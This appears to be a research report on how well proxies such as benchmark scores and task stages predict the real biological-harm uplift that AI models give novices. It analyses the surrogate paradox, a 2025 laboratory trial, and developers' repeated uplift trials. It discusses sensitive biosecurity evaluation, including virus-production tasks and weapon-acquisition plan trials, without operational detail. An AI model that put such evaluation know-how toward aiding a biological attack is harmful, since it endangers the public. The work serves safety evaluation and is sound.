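| Chat assistant | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.032 | 100% |
| Tool-using model | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.064 | 0.040 | 0.104 | 62% |
| Agent with automated equipment | 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.192 | 0.200 | 0.392 | 49% |

The last column shows the proportion of the treatment effect explained, a standard measure of a surrogate's strength. Knowlton and Parast use it to find people for whom a surrogate is good enough. It falls by half here even though the test has not changed.

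The result also depends on who uses the agent and what other tools and equipment they have. A trained biologist might pass the stages with probabilities 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2 unaided. If the agent helps her only at stage three, her proxy ratio is 1 and her overall ratio is 3. A novice without the automated equipment would get no more from the agent than from the tool-using model. If ordinary search tools improved until an unaided novice passed stage one with probability 0.8, an unchanged chat assistant's ratio would drop from 1.8 to about 1.1.

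### When a large gain on the proxy means little

A system can also improve performance on the proxy much more than it increases harm. Suppose that unaided people pass stage one with probability 0.1, stage two with probability 0.4, and stage three with probability 0.001. An AI system that raises the stage one probability to 0.9 has a proxy ratio of 9. The overall ratio is also 9, but the number of people who succeed rises only from 4 to 36 in 100,000. If stage three were impossible, the system would add no successes. The agent in the earlier table had a proxy ratio of 1.8 but added 39,200 successes per 100,000.

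The stages may also not be independent. In the first example, 500 of every 1,000 people pass stage one unaided, and the chat assistant gets another 400 through. Those 400 couldn't have passed unaided, so they may well be worse at the rest of the task. If only 10% of them pass stage two, instead of 40%, they add 8 successes to the original 40. The overall ratio is then 1.2, although the proxy ratio is still 1.8.

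A system might reduce the harm while improving the proxy. If the chat assistant raised the pass rate at stage one to 0.9 but its bad advice lowered the pass rate at stage two from 0.4 to 0.2, the overall success rate would drop from 0.04 to 0.036.

### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox. Their definition requires that improving the surrogate improve the true outcome, not just be correlated with it. Even then, they point out, the signs of the treatment's effect on the surrogate and of the surrogate's effect on the outcome don't determine the sign of the treatment's overall effect on the outcome. They showed that the paradox could occur with surrogates that met any of three existing criteria. According to *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017), one of these was the strong criterion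 that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate.

The paradox can occur without any bypass effect, because the treatment can change the surrogate in different people from those for whom the surrogate matters. In an invented group of 900 novices and 100 experts, 90 novices and 90 experts pass a test without AI. With AI, 360 novices pass but only 60 experts, because some experts trust bad advice over their own judgement. Among those who pass, one in a thousand novices and one in five experts could go on to cause harm. AI therefore raises the number who pass from 180 to 420, while the number who could cause harm falls from about 18 to about 12.

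Evaluators could look for this by analysing novices and experts separately, but they can't check for it in individuals, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment. Margueritte and colleagues note that, for this reason, even infinitely many randomised trials would not show how each person's gain on the surrogate relates to that person's gain on the outcome.

A high correlation between proxy and harm gives little protection. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individual Treatment Regimes*, demonstrate this with two equations:

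S = A + αX + noise

Y = −A + αX + noise

A is 1 for people who receive the treatment and 0 for everyone else, X is a trait that half of people have, and S and Y are the surrogate and the outcome. Treatment raises S by 1 and lowers Y by 1, while X raises both by α. If α is 10, the correlation between S and Y is 0.94, and it approaches 1 as α increases. In an uplift trial, X could be the user's own skill. Skilled people would score higher on the proxy and also be more dangerous, whatever the AI system did. The proposal by Vaccaro and colleagues avoids this particular mistake because it correlates uplift on the proxy with uplift on the target instead of correlating scores.

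*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together exclude the surrogate paradox. Applied to uplift, they require that people with higher proxy scores are at least as likely to cause harm as those with lower scores, that the AI system doesn't lower proxy scores, and that among people with the same proxy score, those with the system are at least as dangerous as those without it. An uplift trial can check only the second condition. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers conditions that can be tested on observed data, but the test needs data on the true outcome from an earlier study, and no such study exists in biology.

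### Transportability

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, ask when researchers may apply a causal result from one setting to another. They call such a result transportable. Their method starts from a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The researcher adds a marker, called a selection variable, wherever a mechanism may differ between the two settings. Leaving a marker out is a claim that the mechanism is the same in both.

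In one of their examples, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group, and researchers want to know its effect in New York, where people are older. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can reweight the results by New York's ages. Suppose instead that they recorded language skills, which are only correlated with age, and New Yorkers score higher. The results need adjusting if New Yorkers score higher because they are older, but not if they are the same age and learn languages earlier. The recorded data look identical in both cases, so the researchers have to know why the scores differ.

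For a surrogate z, which lies between the treatment x and the outcome y, the calculation is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z | do(x))

The star marks the new setting, do(x) means that researchers assign the treatment, and Σ means adding up over all values of z. The first factor comes from the old setting, so researchers can update the old estimate by measuring only the proxy again. Suppose that in the old setting 8% of people who passed stage one completed the task, and nobody who failed it did. If a better chat assistant gets 95% of people through stage one, the new success rate is 0.08 × 0.95 = 0.076, or 7.6%.

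The formula is valid only if, among people with the same proxy result, the probability of the harm doesn't depend on which of the two systems they used. The tool-using model breaks this condition because 16% of those who pass stage one now finish. Evaluators can correct the estimate by also measuring stage two. With the tool-using model, 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of people pass the first two stages, and they still have the old 20% chance at stage three, so the estimate is 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.144, which is correct. For the agent, evaluators would have to measure stage three as well.

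The condition can also fail because of an unmeasured trait. If general skill affects success at both stages, a system that acts only on stage one still changes the mix of people who pass it, as with the 400 extra people above, so the old 8% would be too high.

Pearl and Bareinboim mostly discuss differences between populations, whereas a new type of model is a different treatment. But they mention that predicting the effect of one version of a treatment from experiments with another is a special case of their theory. In their 2011 paper *External Validity and Transportability*, they argue that any definition of a surrogate should include a change in conditions. On their definition, measuring the surrogate in the new setting must be enough to work out the effect on the outcome there, whatever mechanism caused the change. A test of stage one would fail that standard however well it had predicted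 harm from chat assistants, and so would almost any early-stage proxy. The definition is therefore a demanding ideal, but it describes what evaluators need if they don't know how the next system will work.

### Clearing a model and raising an alarm

Evaluators need a better proxy to clear a system, by claiming that any increase in the harm is acceptably small, than to raise an alarm that the system probably increases the harm.

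Evaluators can raise an alarm if the proxy has gone up and the surrogate paradox is unlikely. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele for judging how likely the paradox is. Might the treatment have a negative direct effect on the outcome? Might something else explain the association between surrogate and outcome? Might the treatment affect the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate affects the outcome? If the answer to each is "probably not", evaluators can be fairly confident about the direction of the effect. They don't need to know the slope, and a positive direct effect would only strengthen their case.

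To clear a system, evaluators need upper limits on both the slope and the bypass effect. Even a proxy effect of zero isn't enough, because then yₘ = dₘ and the whole effect on the harm bypasses the proxy. Suppose a system gives no help at stage one but raises the chances of success at stages two and three to 0.8 and 0.6. Its proxy ratio is 1, but it makes overall success six times as likely. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* notes that even a surrogate that meets Prentice's criterion may lack causal necessity, meaning that the treatment can affect the outcome without affecting the surrogate.

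Small samples also make it harder to clear a model. If ten novices try a task with an AI system and all of them fail, the true pass rate could still be 26%, since a rate that high would produce ten failures about 5% of the time. To clear a model, evaluators need the upper end of the prediction interval for harm to be below the level they consider acceptable, whereas the surrogate threshold effect depends on the lower end of a prediction interval.

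A proxy for a stage that everyone must pass can support clearing a system without any knowledge of the other stages. If only 1% of people can pass that stage with the system's full help, overall success can't exceed 1%, however much the system helps elsewhere. This argument relies on the absolute pass rate, not the uplift ratio. It fails if there is a way around the stage, or if attackers have more skill, time or equipment than the people in the trial. Even so, evaluators who hope to clear systems should probably focus on the hardest unavoidable stage rather than the one that is easiest to test.

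The two errors also have different consequences. A false alarm leads to another trial, or to restrictions that keep legitimate researchers from using a helpful system, while wrongly clearing a system could contribute to an attack. It is therefore reasonable to accept a weaker proxy for raising an alarm about a system than for clearing one, though not a proxy so weak that every release raises an alarm.

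A high score on a saturated test can still justify concern, but it no longer shows whether the danger is growing. In the three-stage example, the proxy ratio can never exceed 2 because unaided people already pass stage one half the time, while the overall ratio could in principle reach 25. A saturated test is useless for clearing models because no capable model will score low enough to pass as safe. If a new model scores no higher than a predecessor that had almost nothing left to gain, that doesn't show the new model is no more dangerous.

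Evaluators also use cheap proxies to choose which models to test in an expensive trial. In another invented case from Xu and colleagues, a treatment benefits everyone on both the surrogate and the outcome, but the people who gain most on the surrogate gain least on the outcome. If there is only enough money to treat half of them, choosing by the surrogate selects exactly the wrong half. Evaluators who choose by a benchmark could likewise send the wrong models to the laboratory, even if every model that raised scores also raised the danger.

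### Whether "model type" is the right category

One could object that model types, unlike drug mechanisms, aren't natural classes. A statin blocks the same enzyme in every patient, but a developer can turn a chat assistant into an agent by adding software, without retraining it, as researchers did with a version of o4-mini. The boundaries between types are also vague, since a chat assistant that runs a single web search is technically a tool-using model. A claim that a proxy is "valid for chat assistants" might therefore not apply to any stable set of systems.

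The argument for caution depends on which stages a system acts on, not on the labels, which the objection is right about. Evidence from chat assistants carries over to an agent that helps only with stage one, but no longer applies to a chat assistant that starts to give good advice about stage three, even though its type hasn't changed. Drug class was also just a rough guide, and selection diagrams mark the mechanisms that may differ without using classes of system.

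This reply requires more of evaluators than sorting models into types would. They have to list the stages, know which ones a new system affects, and test that system with the software and equipment a real user could add. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that knowing where two settings differ is more demanding than drawing a causal diagram for one of them. An agent might also skip a stage altogether, which would make the list out of date. Evaluators who can't rule out a change at any stage would have to put a marker on every variable in the diagram, and no evidence from older models would carry over.

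## Benchmarks against laboratory results in the 2025 novice trial

Between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues tested whether models that answer questions about laboratory work well also help novices do the work. They published the results in February 2026. The models came from a generation that had outscored experts on biology benchmarks, but novices who had the models completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet.

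### How the trial worked

Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates. About half studied a biological subject, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The researchers first gave everyone four hours of general training in using LLMs. They then randomly assigned 77 people to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions, and participants were not allowed to study the subject between sessions.

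The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring the amount of a particular RNA in a sample. Hong and colleagues treat cell culture, cloning and virus production as the core sequence because these three tasks model the essential steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

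The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how. Staff trained them only in safety, and participants had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The graders didn't know which group each sample came from.

The LLM group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off, so they can't explain a poor result. The researchers blocked LLMs and search engines' AI summaries for the internet group. Four of the 76 people in that group admitted to occasionally using AI tools, and leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

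### Completion rates

Four of the 77 people with LLMs finished the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). That is an uplift ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results for the separate tasks were more favourable to the LLM group:

| Task | Partial goal: LLM / internet (%) | Completed: LLM / internet (%) | Uplift ratio for completion (95% interval) |
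|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | – | 81.8 / 77.6 | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 75.3 / 64.5 | 68.8 / 55.3 | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 28.6 / 23.7 | 15.6 / 18.4 | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 13.0 / 13.2 | 18.2 / 11.8 | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 18.2 / 9.2 | 10.4 / 6.6 | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| Core sequence | – | 5.2 / 6.6 | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The clearest difference was in cell culture, though it fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the internet group, a significant difference (P = 0.025). This second result is weaker than it looks because the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, and they used a one-sided test, which makes it easier to reach significance in the expected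 direction. The estimated median time to success in cell culture was 31 days for the LLM group, compared with 45 for the internet group.

The trial was too small for success rates this low. Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the LLM group to finish the core sequence. Their largest error was on cloning, where they assumed 58.5% of unaided participants would succeed and only 18.4% did. At the actual success rates, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core sequence and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore only weak evidence that the models gave little help.

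Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says in its post *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the chance of finishing the core sequence is the product of the chances for each task, so one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Luck can have that effect, but the tasks were not independent. Nobody could attempt virus production before succeeding at cell culture. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, about two people in each group would have finished all three tasks. Four people in one group and five in the other did, which suggests that the same capable people tended to succeed at both.

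### The pooled estimate and progress through steps

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The model accounts for differences in task difficulty and participant skill, and it assumes that LLMs have broadly similar effects on different tasks, so results from the other tasks can inform the estimate for a task with few successes. For a typical task of this kind, the estimated uplift ratio is 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying in that range, and the probability that LLMs help at all is 85.5%.

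Hong and colleagues say the upper end of the interval probably rules out effects larger than 2.62-fold. This is the paper's most useful number for anyone worried about these models, but it applies only to an average across tasks and to novices with four hours of training. The data for virus production alone are compatible with a ratio above 3.

The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each participant got. The LLM group was ahead at 21 of them. That count overstates the evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries forward. A separate analysis of the furthest step each person reached avoids this problem and gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that LLMs helped people get further.

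Hong and colleagues argue that progress matters even without more completions, since people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually. But progress is itself a proxy for completion, and an unreliable one in this trial. In cloning, the LLM group led at every step except the last, where it fell behind. In virus production, the two groups reached the partial goal at almost the same rate, yet the LLM group completed the task more often. At least four people in that group completed it without reaching the partial goal, so the goal was evidently not a required step.

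### What a benchmark score predicted

Hong and colleagues chose the three companies' models because they had scored very well on the Virology Capabilities Test and on benchmarks of protocol questions and cloning problems, two kinds of task that LAB-Bench covers. According to Zhang and colleagues, the leading reasoning model outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, even in the experts' own specialities. The trial therefore directly tested whether models that stood out on such benchmarks would be good laboratory assistants for novices.

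In a trial of this size, LLM access produced no detectable improvement on the core sequence. Across individual tasks, uplift did not simply shrink as the work moved from the computer to the bench. Cloning had its own benchmark and depends heavily on reasoning about DNA sequences, which people do on a computer, but it was the only task that fewer people completed with LLMs than without. The LLM group had its clearest advantage in cell culture, which depends on clean handling and on judging by eye whether cells look healthy.

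A high benchmark score might not carry over to the laboratory because novices don't know what to ask, and because errors accumulate over a long task. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly and a task depends on five independent answers, someone who relies on the model throughout will get all five right about 33% of the time.

The participants' experience fits this explanation. People in the LLM group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, though two in five never uploaded an image. Those who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Between the second and eighth weeks, the LLM group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them. Both groups said YouTube was more helpful than any single LLM.

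A single trial cannot show how benchmark scores relate to laboratory uplift, because the trial-level method that medicine uses for surrogates takes only one data point from each trial. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the 2025 result that the two are unrelated. Laboratory uplift might rise steadily with benchmark scores, or it might stay low until models are reliable enough to get a whole sequence of decisions right, and then climb quickly. The 2025 result is compatible with both possibilities, which lead to very different predictions for the next generation.

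Scores have continued to rise since then, and the gains have become harder to interpret. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. They found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide information about current models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks. Researchers think these are the tasks relevant to real-world risk, but that is still a theory, which a trial such as Hong and colleagues' would have to test.

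### The larger uplift on computer tasks

Zhang and colleagues studied novices who used models from about the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Their figure for the gain in accuracy, 4.16, at first appears to be about three times the uplift in the laboratory trial.

Of the study's 57 participants, ten had non-STEM backgrounds and answered the short questions, alternating between working with and without LLMs. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one longer coding task, either with or without LLMs. The well-known result on the Virology Capabilities Test therefore comes from the group of ten, who worked on 60 of its questions.

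| Task set | Novices with LLMs (%) | Novices without (%) | Experts without LLMs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3 | 10.4 | 31.0 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7 | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 77.8 | 16.7 | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 53.4 | 58.2 | – |

Part of the gap between the two studies comes from their use of different measures. The 4.16 is an odds ratio, which exaggerates differences when success is common; the corresponding uplift ratio is about 3.4. In the laboratory trial, cell culture had an uplift ratio of 1.25, but its odds ratio would be 1.79. Putting both studies on the same scale reduces the gap from about 2.9-fold to 2.4-fold, so most of it remains.

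The uplift ratio also depends on how many people succeed without an LLM. More than half of the unaided novices succeeded at cell culture, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.8 even if everyone with an LLM had succeeded. Zhang and colleagues used multiple-answer questions that people had to get entirely right to score, so the unaided rate was very low and a large ratio was possible. But this ceiling explains little about the results for cloning and virus production. Only 18% and 12% of unaided novices completed those tasks, so LLMs could have multiplied success by five or more.

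Time may explain more, because people had at most 90 minutes for each question on the Virology Capabilities Test but up to 156 hours in the laboratory. Over eight weeks, someone with a search engine can find much of what an LLM would have provided on the first day. The faster progress in cell culture is consistent with this, since an early advantage matters less when everyone has weeks to catch up. But Zhang and colleagues found that unaided people's scores hardly improved with time, so longer sessions alone might not have closed the gap.

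The participants also differed in ways that would increase uplift on the computer tasks. Some had tested language models or written prompts before. The ten who answered the short questions knew less biology than the laboratory participants, half of whom studied a biological subject, so they had more to gain from an LLM. Most people who did the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no reward for correct answers, so those without an LLM had little reason to keep trying when they struggled.

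Long-Form Virology, a multi-step design exercise, is the most informative exception. Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the scientific paper that describes the method behind the exercise, and those with LLMs then scored slightly lower than those without. The researchers suggest that, with the paper provided, participants had to read the literature rather than search for it. If so, much of the uplift elsewhere in their study came from help with finding information, and the laboratory participants had far longer to find it unaided. The evidence is imperfect, however, because the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions and some models refused to help.

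The two studies differ in task, time and participants, so researchers cannot tell how much each difference contributes to the remaining gap. To separate these causes, they could give the same novices both the questions and the laboratory work, then check whether those who gained most on the questions also gained most in the laboratory.

### Where the cloning attempts failed

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked more closely at cloning. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they used the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models to reconstruct what each person had done. Before starting laboratory work on this task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA that would fit together and a suitable method for joining them. One would expect an LLM to be useful for this purely computational step.

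Sixty people in the LLM group requested materials. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of them as requesting the correct ones, and 12 went on to succeed. Those figures suggest that people knew what to do and failed because they lacked practical skill. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people actually used in their last attempt and found that 27 had used the wrong pieces, while another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. The whole LLM group then divides up quite differently:

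| Outcome for the 77 people with LLMs | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 17 |
| Wrong pieces or wrong method | 4 | 31 |
| Workable choice, but failed in the laboratory | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 succeeded, or 41%. The original count implied 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the rate "could be as high as" 41%, because the people who used the wrong pieces might have failed in the laboratory anyway. People who chose the right pieces were probably also more careful in the laboratory, so 41% is likely too high for those who didn't.

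Even so, the figure gives a rough estimate of how much good advice could have achieved. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, or 32% of the LLM group. Since 18.4% of the internet group succeeded, the uplift ratio would have been about 1.75 instead of 0.85. Correcting this single step would roughly double the ratio, but 1.75 is only about half the ratio in the study by Zhang and colleagues. A better model could exceed 1.75 only by getting more people to start or by also helping them in the laboratory.

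The recount alone doesn't prove that the models were to blame, since a participant could have ignored good advice. But Rodriguez and colleagues found frequent errors in the conversations, and Hong and colleagues had noted that the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. LLM users submitted their first request for materials sooner than internet users but got the request right at a similar rate. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

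### Hands-on skill or bad advice

People disagree about what the trial shows about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire through practice and can't easily get from written instructions. Some took the result as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects against novices with chatbots. Others thought it showed only that models in mid-2025 weren't good enough. The disagreement matters for the next generation of models because a better model removes bad advice but doesn't necessarily improve its user's manual skill.

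Several results support the first view. Of the 29 people with a workable cloning plan, 17 still failed. Participants' preference for YouTube suggests that they needed to see techniques performed. In both groups, more than four in five people failed at virus production. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that making a virus involves more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. The article adds that the ability to work out why a delicate experiment failed doesn't come from a textbook alone.

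The cell culture results are a problem for this view. Biologists traditionally learn this supposedly tacit skill from a mentor, yet 42 of the 76 people in the internet group (55.3%) taught themselves in eight weeks without AI. Hong and colleagues say that this success rate was much higher than anticipated and challenges the assumption that the task would be difficult, although their sample-size calculation had assumed a rate of 53%.

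The recount supports the second view for cloning, where nearly twice as many people failed with an unworkable plan as with a workable one. But this result can't be extended to the other tasks. Planning errors may have been rarer in virus production, where the researchers supplied the DNA and participants had fewer choices to make. Someone doing the whole project would face both kinds of obstacle in turn, and if one were removed, more people would reach the other.

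Another obstacle fits neither view neatly. An experienced biologist would have noticed that the pieces of DNA didn't fit together, but novices could not tell a wrong answer from a right one. They lacked textbook knowledge, not manual skill. If a new model gave the correct answer, they would not need that knowledge, so the obstacle could disappear even though the users had learned nothing.

SecureBio has some stake in the argument. It created the Virology Capabilities Test, and its staff helped write the study by Zhang and colleagues, so a finding that the laboratory trial understated what LLMs can do supports its other work. However, the recount depends on laboratory notebook entries, which leave less room for interpretation than a judgement about why someone failed.

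### Evidence about 2026 models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that misled participants. The newer models also handle poorly written prompts much better, which matters because novices write many of them. The researchers conclude that future trials could find greater uplift, which implies that the 2025 figure is outdated.

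That is plausible, but better advice on the problems of an old trial is another proxy. Participants who had received different answers would have asked different follow-up questions, and the old conversations can't show how those exchanges would have gone. People also don't always make good use of good answers. On a molecular biology test in Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with access to LLMs scored 25%. And in the 2025 trial, most novices with a workable plan still failed at the laboratory work.

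Newer models still have trouble with some laboratory decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a benchmark from the company Gamow Labs that is unrelated to LAB-Bench, tested AI agents on 20 decisions from the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects. The agents received the evidence available at the time and had to choose the next experiment. Each answer was graded against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next step, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

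This resembles the position of a novice who needs to know what to try next after a failed experiment. The comparison is loose, however. Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that was trivial for a model, which would lower the scores, and a laboratory's actual decision isn't always the only sensible one. Novices in the 2025 trial were also following well-established methods, which require less scientific judgement from a model than original research does. A model that scored 41% on these decisions could therefore still give very good advice on cloning.

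As of autumn 2026, there appears to be no published trial of novices using 2026 models for the same kind of laboratory work. Other recent evidence comes from less direct proxies, such as the expert grading of written attack plans in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) and the uplift trials that developers have repeated on their own successive models. Laboratory trials are slow to organise. According to METR, the 2025 trial took a team of four more than a year of dedicated work, and METR sees a shortage of skilled people, especially for operations, as a bigger obstacle than cost.

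A repeat of the cloning task would be particularly informative because researchers could compare each stage with 2025. They would need to record which plan each person in both groups used and whether that person succeeded. If newer models doubled the number of workable plans and about 40% of those still led to success, bad advice would have been the main obstacle for many of the people who failed in 2025. If the plans improved but the number of completed constructs hardly changed, practical skill would be the limit, and researchers could learn little from further gains on cloning benchmarks about what novices could do at the bench.

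## Repeated uplift trials on successive models, and forecasts made from them

No one has yet repeated the 2025 laboratory trial with newer models. The closest thing to a series of uplift measurements comes from Anthropic, which has given people two tasks that involve writing plans with successive versions of its Claude models. Few other developers publish uplift trials. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one trial by Anthropic and none by six other companies, although OpenAI and Meta had published trials of earlier models.

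Repeating uplift trials on successive models could show how uplift changes from one generation to the next. With enough results, evaluators might be able to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, without recruiting participants. But this works only if the differences between trial results come from the models, and some come from differences in the graders, the participants or the time allowed.

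### Early trials that found no uplift

The first trials found no significant effect. RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, randomly assigning some to use only the internet and others to also use an LLM from the summer of 2023. Gupta and colleagues report a p-value of 0.64, which means that a gap at least as large as RAND's would appear in 64% of such trials if LLMs made no difference. OpenAI gave 100 people, in groups of 25, research tasks related to creating a biological threat. Vaccaro and colleagues list uplift ratios of 0.94 for RAND's trial and 1.15 for OpenAI's.

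Neither result shows that the models of the time were harmless. With so few teams, RAND could have missed a large effect. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing for such cases. In this method, researchers decide beforehand how much uplift would be too much, and claim safety only if the data rule out uplift above that level.

In a 2024 Anthropic trial, eight people carried out basic laboratory protocols with or without Claude. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no sign of uplift. However, everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude, which left little room for a difference between the groups.

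In the same post, Anthropic treats its later results as an update to a null result from 2023, evidently RAND's, and notes that models had improved substantially by mid-2025. Better models probably explain part of the change, but RAND's graders judged the viability of teams' attack plans, while Anthropic's marked individuals' plans for acquiring a weapon. The ratios of 0.94 in 2023 and 2.5 in 2025 are therefore not directly comparable.

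### Anthropic's trials of acquisition plans

In Anthropic's first repeated task, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

Anthropic ran this task twice in early 2025 for the system card of Claude Sonnet 3.7. (A system card is a report on a model's safety tests that the developer publishes with the model.) In May 2025 Anthropic published results for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, along with a new figure for Sonnet 3.7:

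| Model | Internet only (%) | With Claude (%) | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7, outside participants | 24 | 50 | about 2.1 |
| Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic staff | 27 | 57 | about 2.1 |
| Sonnet 3.7, updated rubric | – | – | 1.53 |
| Sonnet 4 | 25 | 42 | 1.70 |
| Opus 4 | 25 | 63 | 2.53 |

Vaccaro and colleagues list the same ratios, rounded, but their table puts the 1.5 for Sonnet 3.7 alongside the two newer models' results without mentioning the rubric. Anthropic explains that the 1.5 comes from Deloitte's updated rubric. Deloitte apparently regraded the plans from the earlier trial, in which case only the grading differed.

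The new rubric lowered Sonnet 3.7's ratio from 2.1 to 1.53, which changes how the later models compare with it. Sonnet 4's ratio of 1.70 is lower than the original 2.1 but slightly higher than 1.53. Opus 4's ratio is only a fifth higher than 2.1 but about 65% higher than 1.53. The change of rubric lowered the ratio by nearly 0.6, while replacing Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 raised it by less than 0.2. Anyone who combined the 2.1 with the newer results in a forecast would be treating a change in the graders' instructions as a change in the models.

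Anthropic also kept the same limits when the rubric changed. It considered a ratio of 2.8 or less acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more a significant additional risk. If the old rubric had raised Opus 4's ratio in the same proportion as Sonnet 3.7's, Opus 4 would have scored about 3.5, above the lower limit. This is only an illustration, because a rubric may not affect every model equally. The rubric change did not affect the decision, because Anthropic considered Opus 4's actual ratio of 2.53 too close to the lower limit and gave the model stronger safeguards.

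No model could have reached the upper limit of 5, because people without Claude averaged 25% and even perfect plans from everyone with Claude would have given a ratio of 4. Anthropic had an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, which presumably meant the average score of 80% that it had set for Sonnet 3.7.

The ratios are also imprecise, since each group had only 8 to 10 people. Anthropic gives margins of ±13 points for the internet group and the Opus 4 group, and ±11 for the Sonnet 4 group. If these are 95% margins, the true ratio could be from about 1.4 to 4.4 for Opus 4 and from about 0.95 to 3.0 for Sonnet 4. This would fit with Vaccaro and colleagues' table, which lists Opus 4's uplift as significant but not Sonnet 4's. Small groups make it especially hard to compare models with each other. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial would need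 about 37 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model whose users average 50% and one whose users average 63%.

The participants who used Sonnet 4 had an early version that Anthropic thinks was less capable than the released one. The comparison between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 is otherwise the cleanest in the table, because Anthropic measured both against the same internet group.

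### Virology protocols and a retest at Amazon

In Anthropic's second repeated task, people with PhD-level expertise wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a virus that is hard to work with. Anthropic reported three results in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card in November 2025. Dividing each score by its uplift ratio gives the internet-only scores below.

| Model | Score with Claude | Score with internet only | Uplift ratio | Gain in percentage points | Critical failures |
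|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 0.31 | 1.32 | 10 | 9.57 |
| Opus 4 | 0.498 | 0.27 | 1.82 | 22 | 8.36 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 0.34 | 1.97 | 33 | 5.8 |

Progress appears to have levelled off when measured by the ratios, which rose by 0.50 and then by 0.15, but to have continued at almost the same pace when measured by the gains in points. The two measures differ because the internet-only group in the Opus 4.5 trial did better than those in earlier trials. All participants in that trial had four days, compared with two in the Opus 4 trial.

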